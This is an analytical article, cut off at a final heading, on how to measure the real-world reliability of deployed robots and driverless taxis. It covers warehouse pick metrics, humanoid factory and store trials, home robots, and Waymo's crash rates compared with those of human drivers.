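Once a robot passes its acceptance test, it has to work whole shifts, and part of every shift is lost to delays that a success rate doesn't count, such as waiting for someone to clear a jam or replace a broken hose. Site managers therefore also measure output, stops and damage. None of these measures has a single agreed definition, so a vendor can often choose the definition that makes its robot look best.

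### One shift on several measures

In an invented log of an eight-hour shift, the picking arm worked for 390 minutes, waited 30 minutes for bins to arrive, and stood still for 60 minutes while people dealt with 12 problems. Eleven were jams that took two minutes each to fix. The twelfth was a split vacuum hose, which took 38 minutes to replace.

The arm made 3,250 picks, of which 65 failed. In 48 of those, it missed the item and tried again. Eleven caused the jams, four crushed an item, and two put an extra item into a box, which nobody noticed until packing.

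| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3,185 successes / 3,250 picks | 98% |
| Successful picks per working hour | 3,185 / 6.5 | 490 |
| Successful picks per scheduled hour | 3,185 / 8 | 398 |
| Picks between interventions | 3,250 / 12 | 271 |
| Working time between interventions | 390 minutes / 12 | 32.5 minutes |
| Damage rate | 4 / 3,250 | 0.12% |
| Uptime, if only the broken hose counts as lost time | 442 / 480 minutes | 92% |
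| Uptime, if all stops and waiting count | 390 / 480 minutes | 81% |
| Mean time between failures, if only breakdowns count | 6.5 hours / 1 | 6.5 hours |
| Mean time between failures, if failed picks count too | 390 minutes / 66 | 5.9 minutes |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 98% success, 490 picks an hour, 92% uptime and 6.5 hours between failures. The site manager gets 398 picks an hour, has to send someone over every 40 minutes, and finds four crushed items in one shift, although the target set earlier allowed one a week.

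The 6.5-hour figure is also based on a single breakdown. If breakdowns occur at random, the 95% interval for the true average time between breakdowns runs from about 1.2 hours to 257 hours, so one shift gives almost no information about how often hoses split.

Uptime depends on how often a robot stops and how long each stop lasts. If a robot works for an average time M between stops and each stop lasts R, its uptime is M/(M + R), not counting time spent waiting for bins. In the log, M is 32.5 minutes and R is 5 minutes, so uptime is 87%. A robot that worked for 6.5 hours and then stopped for one hour would also score 87%, but it would need a mechanic once instead of interrupting people all day. A buyer should therefore ask for both M and R.

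### Warehouse counts

Some of the largest published counts come from Amazon, whose Robin arms lift packages one at a time out of a pile. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the fleet was handling up to 6 million packages a day and had handled over 2 billion in total. Amazon probably wouldn't use the system at that scale unless it was useful, but the totals don't give a failure rate. At the peak daily volume, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 6,000 failures a day, and 1% would mean 60,000.

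Robin also differs from the learned policies described so far. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a learned model that estimates each possible pick's chance of success from production data and ranks the picks. The system then checks the best ones for collisions. The learned model chooses among picks but does not control the arm's motion, which probably limits the mistakes it can make.

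A later version also uses learning to adjust the proposed picks and to choose which suction cups to use. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of this version on over 2 million picks in test cells that resemble Robin's stations. The failure rate was 20% lower than with picks proposed by hand-written rules, and with so many picks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a fall from 5% to 4% and a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% are both reductions of 20%, so a buyer would also need to know the actual failure rates.

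*Stow* (2025) describes a more useful way of counting, applied to a harder job. An Amazon robot pushes items into fabric storage compartments that may already hold other goods. People labelled the outcomes of the latest 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse and distinguished failures by consequence. In an "unproductive" cycle, for example, the robot doesn't get the item in but keeps hold of it, so it loses only time and can try again later. Damage means any defect the robot causes to the item or to goods already in the compartment.

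A sample of 100,000 attempts is large enough to measure even rare damage precisely. If 200 attempts caused damage, the 95% interval for the damage rate would run from about 0.17% to 0.23%. But Amazon's definition of damage is broad, and a scuffed box may count the same as a smashed bottle.

The robot also succeeded more often when it placed items into free space than when it first had to sweep other items aside. Refusing every compartment that needed sweeping would have raised its success rate but left more items for people to stow by hand.

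Published warehouse figures for humanoids are more limited. Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit has moved over 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, under a contract signed in June 2024. That averages about 120 totes a day over the 28 months to October 2026. Agility also reports over 65,000 operating hours, but these cover all its customers, so they can't be used to calculate totes per hour at the GXO warehouse. Báo Mới notes that the companies published these numbers themselves and left out operating costs. The numbers also don't include failures or interventions.

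### Two factory runs

The Shanghai company AGIBOT has published more, though its figures conflict. Its G2 robots load tablets into test fixtures at a factory in Nanchang owned by the manufacturer Longcheer. In the announcement on its website, AGIBOT (2026) claims a success rate of "over 99%" in continuous operation, but in the version it sent to the press a day later, the figure is "over 99.9%". At the stated 3,000 tablets a shift, the first figure allows up to 30 failures and the second up to three.

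CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without an error. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.13%, which comes close to supporting the stronger claim. But AGIBOT gives 19 to 20 seconds per operation, and at that pace one robot can do only about 1,500 operations in eight hours. Either several robots shared the 2,283 tasks, or one operation can include more than one task. AGIBOT also reports over 140 hours of cumulative operation. If that total includes the eight hours, a buyer should ask about errors during the remaining 132 or more.

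AGIBOT puts the loss from downtime below 4% and calls human intervention "minimal". The percentage doesn't show how often people had to help, because a robot loses about 4% of its time whether it stops for two minutes every 50 minutes or for an hour once a day. The setup time is also unclear, since AGIBOT gives 36 hours for integration into the line, while a Longcheer manager mentions four months in the same announcement. Both figures could be right if the 36 hours cover only the final installation.

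An earlier AGIBOT demonstration provides even less evidence of reliability. China Daily's *Shanghai-made robots revolutionize industrial automation with commercial application* (2025) describes a three-hour livestream from a car-parts factory, with over 800 transfers "per shift" and "near-perfect accuracy". It doesn't give the number of failures, and some of the 800 transfers may have happened outside the livestream.

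Xiaomi's run of November 2026 raises the question of what eight hours of work means. Two humanoids took flexible trim panels out of containers at the company's car factory and placed them in racks in the order the cars would reach the line. In a post quoted in Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026), Xiaomi called this an eight-hour task and said its robot can detect and correct anomalies autonomously.

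The most careful account, Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce*, is based on Xiaomi's six-minute video. A counter in the video reaches 8 hours and 5 minutes of work, with breaks for recharging after 3:02 and 6:03. Xiaomi didn't say how long the breaks lasted. If each took an hour, the run took over ten hours and the robots worked for 80% of it. The robots also waited whenever a parts trolley had to be exchanged, according to the Russian site iXBT's article *Два гуманоидных робота Xiaomi отработали на автомобильном заводе более 8 часов* (2026). It is unclear whether the counter kept running during these waits.

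The Insider's *Человекоподобные роботы Xiaomi впервые отработали восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе компании* reports that in the second half of an eight-hour shift at Xiaomi's car factory, one humanoid dropped a panel and a wheeled robot picked it up. No person had to act, so this wasn't an intervention, but a site that relies on such help has to pay for the third robot. Smaller mistakes would be nearly impossible to see in the video, because at its top speed of 100 times normal, a two-second missed grasp lasts about one frame.

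Xiaomi says that the robots met the station's needs for the day, but it has not published the number of panels, the success rate or the number of human interventions. The run is decent evidence that the hardware can keep going, but without those figures it can't be compared with a target per panel.

Xiaomi disclosed more about a test in March, when a humanoid fitted self-tapping nuts for three hours at 76 seconds a cycle. It succeeded in 90.2% of cycles, where success meant fitting the nuts on both sides at once. At most 142 cycles fit in three hours, so about 14 failed, or one every 13 minutes. Estado de Minas reports that the 98% Xiaomi achieved in July was on harder tasks. The two tests may not have measured the same job, so the pace of improvement calculated earlier from these two figures is doubtful.

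### A day in a convenience store

On 2 and 3 November 2026, AGIBOT livestreamed six G2 robots working for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. The company's own tally appears in IT之家's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”*.

| Task | Completed |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and handing over orders | 369 |
| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Clearing tables | 128 |
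| Serving hot food | 126 |
| Total | 1,730 |

(Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) gives 167 portions of food, but the categories add up to 1,730 only with 126.)

Greetings, which are hard to get wrong, make up 39% of the total. The tally also covers only completed tasks, so nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing the number of attempts.

The restocking robot completed 277 checks and refills, but AGIBOT judged its work inadequate because it showed too little initiative. Qubit reports that it didn't notice how fast goods were selling and left gaps on the shelves. Even the number of attempts would not have been enough to judge the robot, because refills it never attempted would not count as failures. The shop would need a measure based on the work to be done, such as the share of the day each product was out of stock.

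The cleaning robot's success rate would understate how serious one of its failures was. During the night it found the rubbish bin full, left its route and went out of the shop. One failure alongside 128 cleared tables would hardly affect the rate, but a robot that wanders into the street could hurt someone.

Accounts of the trial already differ from AGIBOT's version. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, writes that four of the six robots "finished". According to IT之家, however, all six were on duty for the 24 hours, and four passed what AGIBOT staged as a probation period. The result is not a 67% success rate, because AGIBOT graded its own robots and did not say what counted as a pass.

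The livestream was a good choice because it meant AGIBOT could not pick the best of several days afterward or leave out the two worst robots. But Qubit points out that AGIBOT didn't say how many people worked behind the scenes or what the maintenance cost.

### What to ask a vendor

Robot demonstrations can easily leave out how much people helped. Estado de Minas reports that people remotely controlled Tesla's Optimus robots at the company's "We, Robot" event, and that Tesla had not told the public beforehand. AGIBOT was more candid about a record 106-kilometre walk from Suzhou to Shanghai, in which its A2 humanoid never fell. 鍾 reports in *機器人從蘇州走到上海 106公里沒摔跤 卡在補給* that the robot walked semi-autonomously, only between ten at night and six in the morning, with a supply vehicle for its batteries. The walk is good evidence that the robot's balance and motors are reliable, but it does little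 to show that the robot can cross a city alone.

A vendor can also raise its reported success rate by excluding difficult items. If a site sends 150 of every 1,000 items to people because they are heavy or shiny, and the arm succeeds with 99% of the rest, it handles 84% of the site's items. Excluding those items may be sensible, but the buyer still has to pay someone to pick them.

Another weakness of recorded videos is that viewers see only the attempts the company chose. If a robot gets through a long task without a mistake in one attempt out of ten, a company that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one perfect video.

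The buyer can ask the following questions about any published result:

1. How many attempts did the robot make, over what period, and did the vendor choose the period before or after seeing the results?
2. Which items, places or hours did the vendor exclude?
3. How many times did a person act, on site or remotely, and for how long? Who put the scene back in order between attempts?
4. How much time passed by the clock, including charging, waiting and repairs?
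5. How many items did the robot damage or deliver wrongly, and who checked?
6. What was the worst hour or day?
7. Did the same checkpoint run throughout, and is it the one for sale?

Neely suggests that the buyer ask the vendor for the exception log, which records how often the robot stops, what it does then and who notices. This is better than asking for a higher success rate, because a vendor that has run robots at real sites should already have such a log. The log leaves out failures that nobody noticed, but the buyer can look for those by having her own staff check a random sample of boxes for a week.

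### Trials as a condition of purchase

A buyer with enough bargaining power can make its order depend on how well the robots perform in tests. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes one such plan. From 2027, the two companies will test Apptronik's Apollo humanoid in working warehouses on several jobs, including picking, moving totes, packing and sorting. They will assess each job against jointly agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 over four years, starting in North America in late 2027.

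"Up to 1,000" sets no minimum, so the announcement isn't evidence that Apollo is reliable. The arrangement is still good, because the vendor should lose orders if results are poor. How well it works depends on the targets, which the companies have not published.

Before the trial, the buyer should fix its length and the number of failures it allows. If she will accept one intervention in 500 picks, she could run 10,000 picks, about 20 hours of work, and allow up to 12 interventions. A robot that needs one intervention in 1,000 picks would pass this trial 79% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier test of 1,500 picks without a failure. A robot that needs one in 500 would pass the longer trial only 4% of the time, so that trial is fairer to the vendor and no riskier for the buyer.

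The more jobs an unfit robot is tested on, the more likely it is to pass at least one by luck. If a robot is unfit for all five jobs tested and has a 5% chance of passing each job's trial by luck, it will pass at least one 23% of the time. Approving each job separately, as GXO and Apptronik intend, limits the effect of a mistaken approval to that job.

GXO's existing work with Agility shows what passing a gate might look like to outsiders. After the Georgia deployment, GXO decided to put Digit into two more warehouses from early 2027. Because GXO has seen the intervention records, its decision is some evidence that they were acceptable. The strength of that evidence is unclear because neither the price nor the number of robots is public.

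### Why homes are harder to measure

Warehouse robots can repeat the same job thousands of times a day in one building. Homes differ in layout, lighting and belongings, so testing a robot on a hundred tasks in one kitchen gives little information about how it will perform in another. Suppose a robot's success rate averages 90% across homes, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between them. Testing it on 50 tasks in each of ten homes estimates that average with a standard error of 3.4 points. Spreading the same 500 tasks over 50 homes, with ten in each, reduces the standard error to 1.9 points. A maker with a fixed budget should therefore test in more homes, even though each one takes time to set up.

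Tasks at home also lack clear endpoints. If someone asks a robot to tidy the kitchen and it puts away nine of ten things, it has done 90% of the work or failed the task, depending on how success is defined. It may have been right to leave the tenth thing, if that was a mug the owner wanted left out. Testers can list the required end state in advance, such as no dishes on the counter and the milk in the fridge, but households won't write such a list for every task.

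Reports of the one home result Xiaomi has published differ on whether it was a single long run or more than 50 separate ones. According to *Гуманоидные роботы Xiaomi уже работают по 8 часов на заводе* (2026), on iXBT, a system based on the model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 can carry out more than 50 consecutive actions in three rooms of a company apartment complex, over more than 30 minutes. Estado de Minas describes more than 50 sequences of tasks in employees' apartments.

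If the result was one run of 50 actions without a mistake, and Xiaomi made only one attempt, the rule of three puts the success rate per action above about 94%. If the run was the best of many, the true rate could be much lower. Apartments in one company complex probably also resemble each other more than a random sample of homes would, so in either case the result is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in homes elsewhere.

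Once a home robot is sold, nobody has the job of counting its failures. Residents may remember a broken glass but forget the four times they nudged the robot when it was stuck. The robot could record everything, but its cameras would then film people in their bedrooms. One compromise is to save video only around an alarm, which protects privacy reasonably well but misses failures that don't trigger an alarm.

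A better compromise might be to ask residents about a random sample of tasks. If each home robot does 20 tasks a day and its app asks about two of them, 1,000 homes would produce 14,000 answers a week without collecting any images. At the earlier limit of one failure in 140 tasks, residents would report about 100 failures a week. Skipped questions could still bias the result, for instance if people answer mainly when they are annoyed.

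Remote operators can hide failures in homes too. If one of the maker's employees steers the robot through a task it can't do alone, the residents count the task as a success. The maker should publish separate totals for tasks the robot completed alone, completed with remote help and didn't complete. Remote help also conflicts with privacy, because the operator has to see the room.

### Records that different sites could share

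Warehouses are closest to having a shared measure of reliability. A scale or barcode scanner can check each pick, and managers already count picks per hour, but they would still have to agree on whether a retry counts as a failure. Factories share measures of output and cycle time, but AGIBOT and Xiaomi don't report the number of interventions, so their figures can't be compared on that. Shops and homes don't yet have an agreed list of tasks or an agreed way to score them.

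Ando proposes a "deployment-evidence card", a short standard form to accompany published results. It would list the robot, the site, the length of the test, the number of trials, the number and type of interventions, the setup effort, and the conditions the robot can't handle. It would also record the time spent on remote control and how hard it is for a person to get the robot working again. Ando worries about human work that results often leave out, such as when a robot has few recorded collisions but a trained engineer keeps restarting it.

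The card's most useful rule may be that companies must write "not measured" for anything nobody measured. A company could still publish a video of an eight-hour shift, but on the card it would have to give a number for interventions or write "not measured".

Neely's exception log and the labelled attempts in *Stow* would contain more detail than the card. A log lists individual stops, so a buyer can see that most of them happened after deliveries of new packaging. Labels on every attempt, including the successful ones, also let the buyer calculate rates and find failures that caused no stop. Labelling takes the most work, since somebody has to look at each attempt. A site could label everything for the first few weeks, then keep the log and label a random sample. The card can then summarise both. For any of these records to be comparable, each entry would need to include the policy version,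 because a retrained model may fail in different ways.

Ando prefers automatic records from the robot's sensors and software over labels that people add later from memory. The automatic records can contain floor plans, customer data and embarrassing failures, so companies have good reasons not to share them.

Ando also acknowledges that nobody has tested on a large scale whether the proposed measures predict how a deployment will go. To test this, Ando suggests that researchers score robots on the measures at the start of many trial deployments, then count later interventions per hour of operation. If robots with better initial scores didn't need fewer interventions, the measures or their weights would have to change.

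## Measuring reliability on roads

Driverless taxis have better field data than any of the robots described so far. A company that publishes its total mileage can't leave out the miles from a bad shift. In the United States, it must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Human drivers on the same streets provide a benchmark, while nobody keeps comparable records for household tasks, such as how often people drop things when clearing a table.

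Most of this evidence concerns Waymo, whose crash rates measure a complete service rather than a learned policy alone. That service includes sensors, remote assistants, a rule of keeping to the speed limit and, as Quartz (2026) notes, roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of the figures below isolates the contribution of the learned parts of the software. A robot developer can copy Waymo's method of counting failures, but she can't infer anything about her own policy from Waymo's low crash rate.

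### How many miles are enough

Crashes are rare and mostly independent of each other, so statisticians usually model them with the Poisson distribution. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the probability of exactly k crashes in n miles is

(λn)ᵏ × e^(−λn) / k!

A company that has x crashes in n miles estimates its crash rate as x/n. When x is above about 30, the 95% interval is roughly (x ± 1.96√x)/n. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, or about 183 crashes. The interval is 183 ± 27 crashes, or 0.58 to 0.77 per million miles.

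The relative precision of an estimated crash rate depends only on the number of crashes observed. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes. Observing that many injury crashes is feasible, but fatal crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous number of miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates these distances. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

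| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a true 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo's mileage now exceeds every figure in the last column but none in the middle one. At the four million miles a week it was driving in February 2026, Waymo would need another four decades to reach 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not prove safety before release. That is still true of deaths, but a company already running a large service can now measure injuries well.

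### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The table gives the number of crashes Waymo's cars had and the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
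| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Waymo counts every crash involving its cars in which anyone involved reports an injury, regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the Waymo. The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo then weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense districts than in quiet ones.

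Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the correction raises the benchmark from 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks, because there is no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported, and police probably hear about most serious-injury crashes. The national figure of 32% may be wrong for a particular city, but even without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be 74% lower than the human one.

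The correction matters more for claims about how many people were helped. On its blog, Waymo (2026) reports the difference of 841 crashes as "at least 841 people" who avoided an injury. Without the correction, the difference would be about 510 crashes.

Anyone who repeats this comparison has to count crashed vehicles on both sides. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but it would seem twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Police in the United States recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so the mistake is large.

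The improvement also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 where the benchmark predicts 169, or 48% fewer, probably because a car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can stop them from hitting it. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

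### The Insurance Institute's comparison

Those figures are Waymo's own, so a check by outsiders is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). To account for unreported crashes, they removed minor crashes from Waymo's rate instead of raising the human rate.

NHTSA's records for 2021 to 2024 contain many events that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour. The researchers reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called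 the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They kept 22% of these crashes, including the doubtful ones.

Of these, 64 involved Waymo's cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the rate was 81% lower.

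The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Without this filter, Waymo's driverless cars would have 372 reported crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The filter rejected 308 of these, and about 139 of those would have to be crashes that people normally report for Waymo's rate to match the human one. The records mention police involvement in 16% of all the rejected crashes. If that share also holds for Waymo and all of those crashes belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human one. The filter could therefore be quite inaccurate without reversing the conclusion, though it could change the size of the gap considerably.

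In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers', by 3% in the paper and 4% in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against its benchmark of 3.25. This measure is different from the study's, but it suggests that the early result was due to the small sample.

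Both comparisons use NHTSA's crash reports and Waymo's own mileage figures, so they are not fully independent. If Waymo overstated its mileage, it would look safer than it is in both.

### How the choice of streets changes the result

The studies disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports an injury crash rate there 90% below that of human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the smaller reduction. The choice of streets is probably at least as important, judging by the injury rates per million miles.

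| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Humans, Waymo's benchmark | Humans, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles would be 1.33 and 1.69, almost the same as those of Teoh and colleagues. Its San Francisco benchmark would still be 4.56, more than three times theirs. Teoh and colleagues' human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city itself during the study. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the districts its cars visit most.

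Waymo's method is better in principle, since a car that works on crowded streets should be compared with people who drive there, but its result is sensitive to how the company matches streets. A more cautious comparison uses the figures least favourable to Waymo, which are all of its reported injury crashes and the uncorrected human rates from Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's rate is then 47% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 50% to 63% lower in the other three cities. These percentages are rough because the two sets of figures cover different periods, but it is hard to explain such large gaps by the choice of benchmark alone.

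Some differences in driving conditions remain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so these shares can't be converted into crash rates. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. This may simply mean that Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, which would put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. None of its cities has much snow, so the data can't be used to judge how well it drives in snow.

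### New cars, empty cars and careful drivers

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and have better safety equipment, which could explain part of the gap. To test this, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles with claims for human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. If those figures are right, the age of the fleet explains very little of the gap. Waymo was again involved in the study, but insurers have money at stake in getting such rates right.

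A driverless car often has nobody in it, so fewer people can get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Of the occupied cars, 45% were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 19% of the empty ones. If the two percentages had been equal at 45%, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Airbag deployments also suggest that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction, since airbags fire in an empty Waymo too, and deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

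A stronger objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

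A rough calculation shows how much the choice might matter. Kalra and Paddock cite older figures in which alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares applied to injury crashes, and none of those crashes would have happened without these factors, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 1.75 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 62% lower. A regulator who used a careful driver as the standard, as the European guidance suggests, would therefore probably reach the same conclusion about injuries, but with a smaller margin.

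### Why the total does not settle fatal crashes

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, which is within 2% of Kalra and Paddock's failure-free distance. But their calculation applies only if nobody died, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so up to three could have been fatal, or more if Waymo had not yet obtained some of the police reports. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, when the cars had driven about 50 million miles.

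The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. In the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were just as dangerous, they would have a 1.7% chance of one fatal crash or none over that distance, and a 6% chance of two or fewer. One or none would therefore be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two or three would not be enough.

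That assumes the urban average applies to the streets where Waymo drives. With the stricter benchmark of sober, alert drivers, the expected number drops below three, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the usual 95% standard. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Even a fleet with a fifth of the national death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, which would fail Kalra and Paddock's test.

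The best evidence about deaths is indirect. Three serious crashes occurred where 58 were expected, a reduction of at least about 85% even allowing for chance, and many fatal crashes have the same causes as serious ones. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can leave out things that matter on a real road, and neither result would reveal a rare fault that kills people without first causing many injuries.

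### Failures that an average hides

An overall crash rate can fall while a specific danger goes unnoticed. Suppose Waymo's cars drove normally except near stopped school buses, where their injury crash rate was 50 times as high. If 0.1% of their miles were near stopped school buses, this would add only about nine crashes to Waymo's 183. The company could still report 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though the added danger would be almost entirely to children.

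Finding such a fault requires individual reports, sorted by circumstance. According to IIHS, NHTSA set up its crash reporting primarily to track defects and enforce recalls, so the data are better suited to finding faults than to comparisons with human drivers. A recall addresses a particular defect, and a manufacturer can't avoid one by citing a good average. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The injury rate counts this crash the same as one in which an adult gets a sore neck from being rear-ended.

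Pooling software versions can hide a fault in the same way. Waymo's total combines every version that has driven without a human. Its developers keep changing the software, and a new version can behave differently, as a retrained policy can. If a new version tripled the injury crash rate for a week, it would cause about eight crashes in that week's four million miles, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69. The problem would be visible much sooner in the weekly count, because at the usual rate, chance would produce eight or more crashes in fewer than one week in a hundred.

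Waymo replies that researchers have long combined different versions of safety technology, and that dividing the data makes each result less certain. Both points are fair. It also notes that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast. The published figures make a large recent decline in safety unlikely, unless police reports for the latest crashes were still missing. Quartz reports 94% fewer serious crashes over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, which implies about three such crashes, the same total as in June. There were apparently no new ones in the 50 million miles since, over which human drivers would have had about 11. There is too little data to tell whether the newest version is better or worse than the one before.

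Waymo's crash rate leaves out some failures. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which a Honda driver tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The company says police records don't count untouched vehicles either, so counting them only for Waymo would be unfair. That is right for a comparison with human drivers, but it means the comparison can't show how often other people crash because a driverless car behaved oddly.

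Crash counts also leave out the San Francisco stall and the car that passed a stopped school bus if nobody hit anything. Waymo points out that a crash does count if someone runs into one of its stopped cars. But a blocked fire engine doesn't count, and neither does a child who steps back onto the kerb just in time. To track these events, a city needs separate counts of blocked roads, traffic violations and near misses, each divided by miles driven.

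Waymo excludes freeways from its safety comparison because, it says, it has too few freeway miles for a statistical analysis. Its record on city streets doesn't show that its cars are safer than people at 65 miles an hour, because crashes at that speed have different causes and worse consequences, and stopping in the lane is far more dangerous. Freeway driving needs a separate mileage total and benchmark.

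### Why disengagement counts mislead

Before driverless services had covered many miles, the public often had only records of test driving. California required companies to report the miles they drove in autonomous mode and their disengagements, the times a person took over from the automated system. Miles per disengagement is not necessarily a good measure of reliability.

The takeover rate depends heavily on how cautious the test drivers are. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 10,000 miles, and each company's drivers prevent one crash. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, which they do 20 times. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over four times. The first company's cars seem five times less reliable, although they are the same and its testing is safer. The company could improve its rate by telling its drivers to wait longer, or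 by moving the tests to an empty suburb.

A better measure would count only the takeovers that prevented a crash. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers can analyse each takeover afterwards to estimate whether the car would have crashed without it. This takes simulation and some judgement, so results from different companies are comparable only if they all use the same method. Teoh and colleagues used a similar rule, counting the automation as still driving when a test driver took over only to avoid an imminent crash and the crash happened anyway. Otherwise a company could avoid blame by having its drivers grab the wheel just before impact.

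When a car has no human driver, nobody on board can disengage the self-driving system. The closest equivalent to a disengagement rate is then the rate of requests for remote help, which all seven companies refused to give Senator Markey's office.

### What is known about other operators

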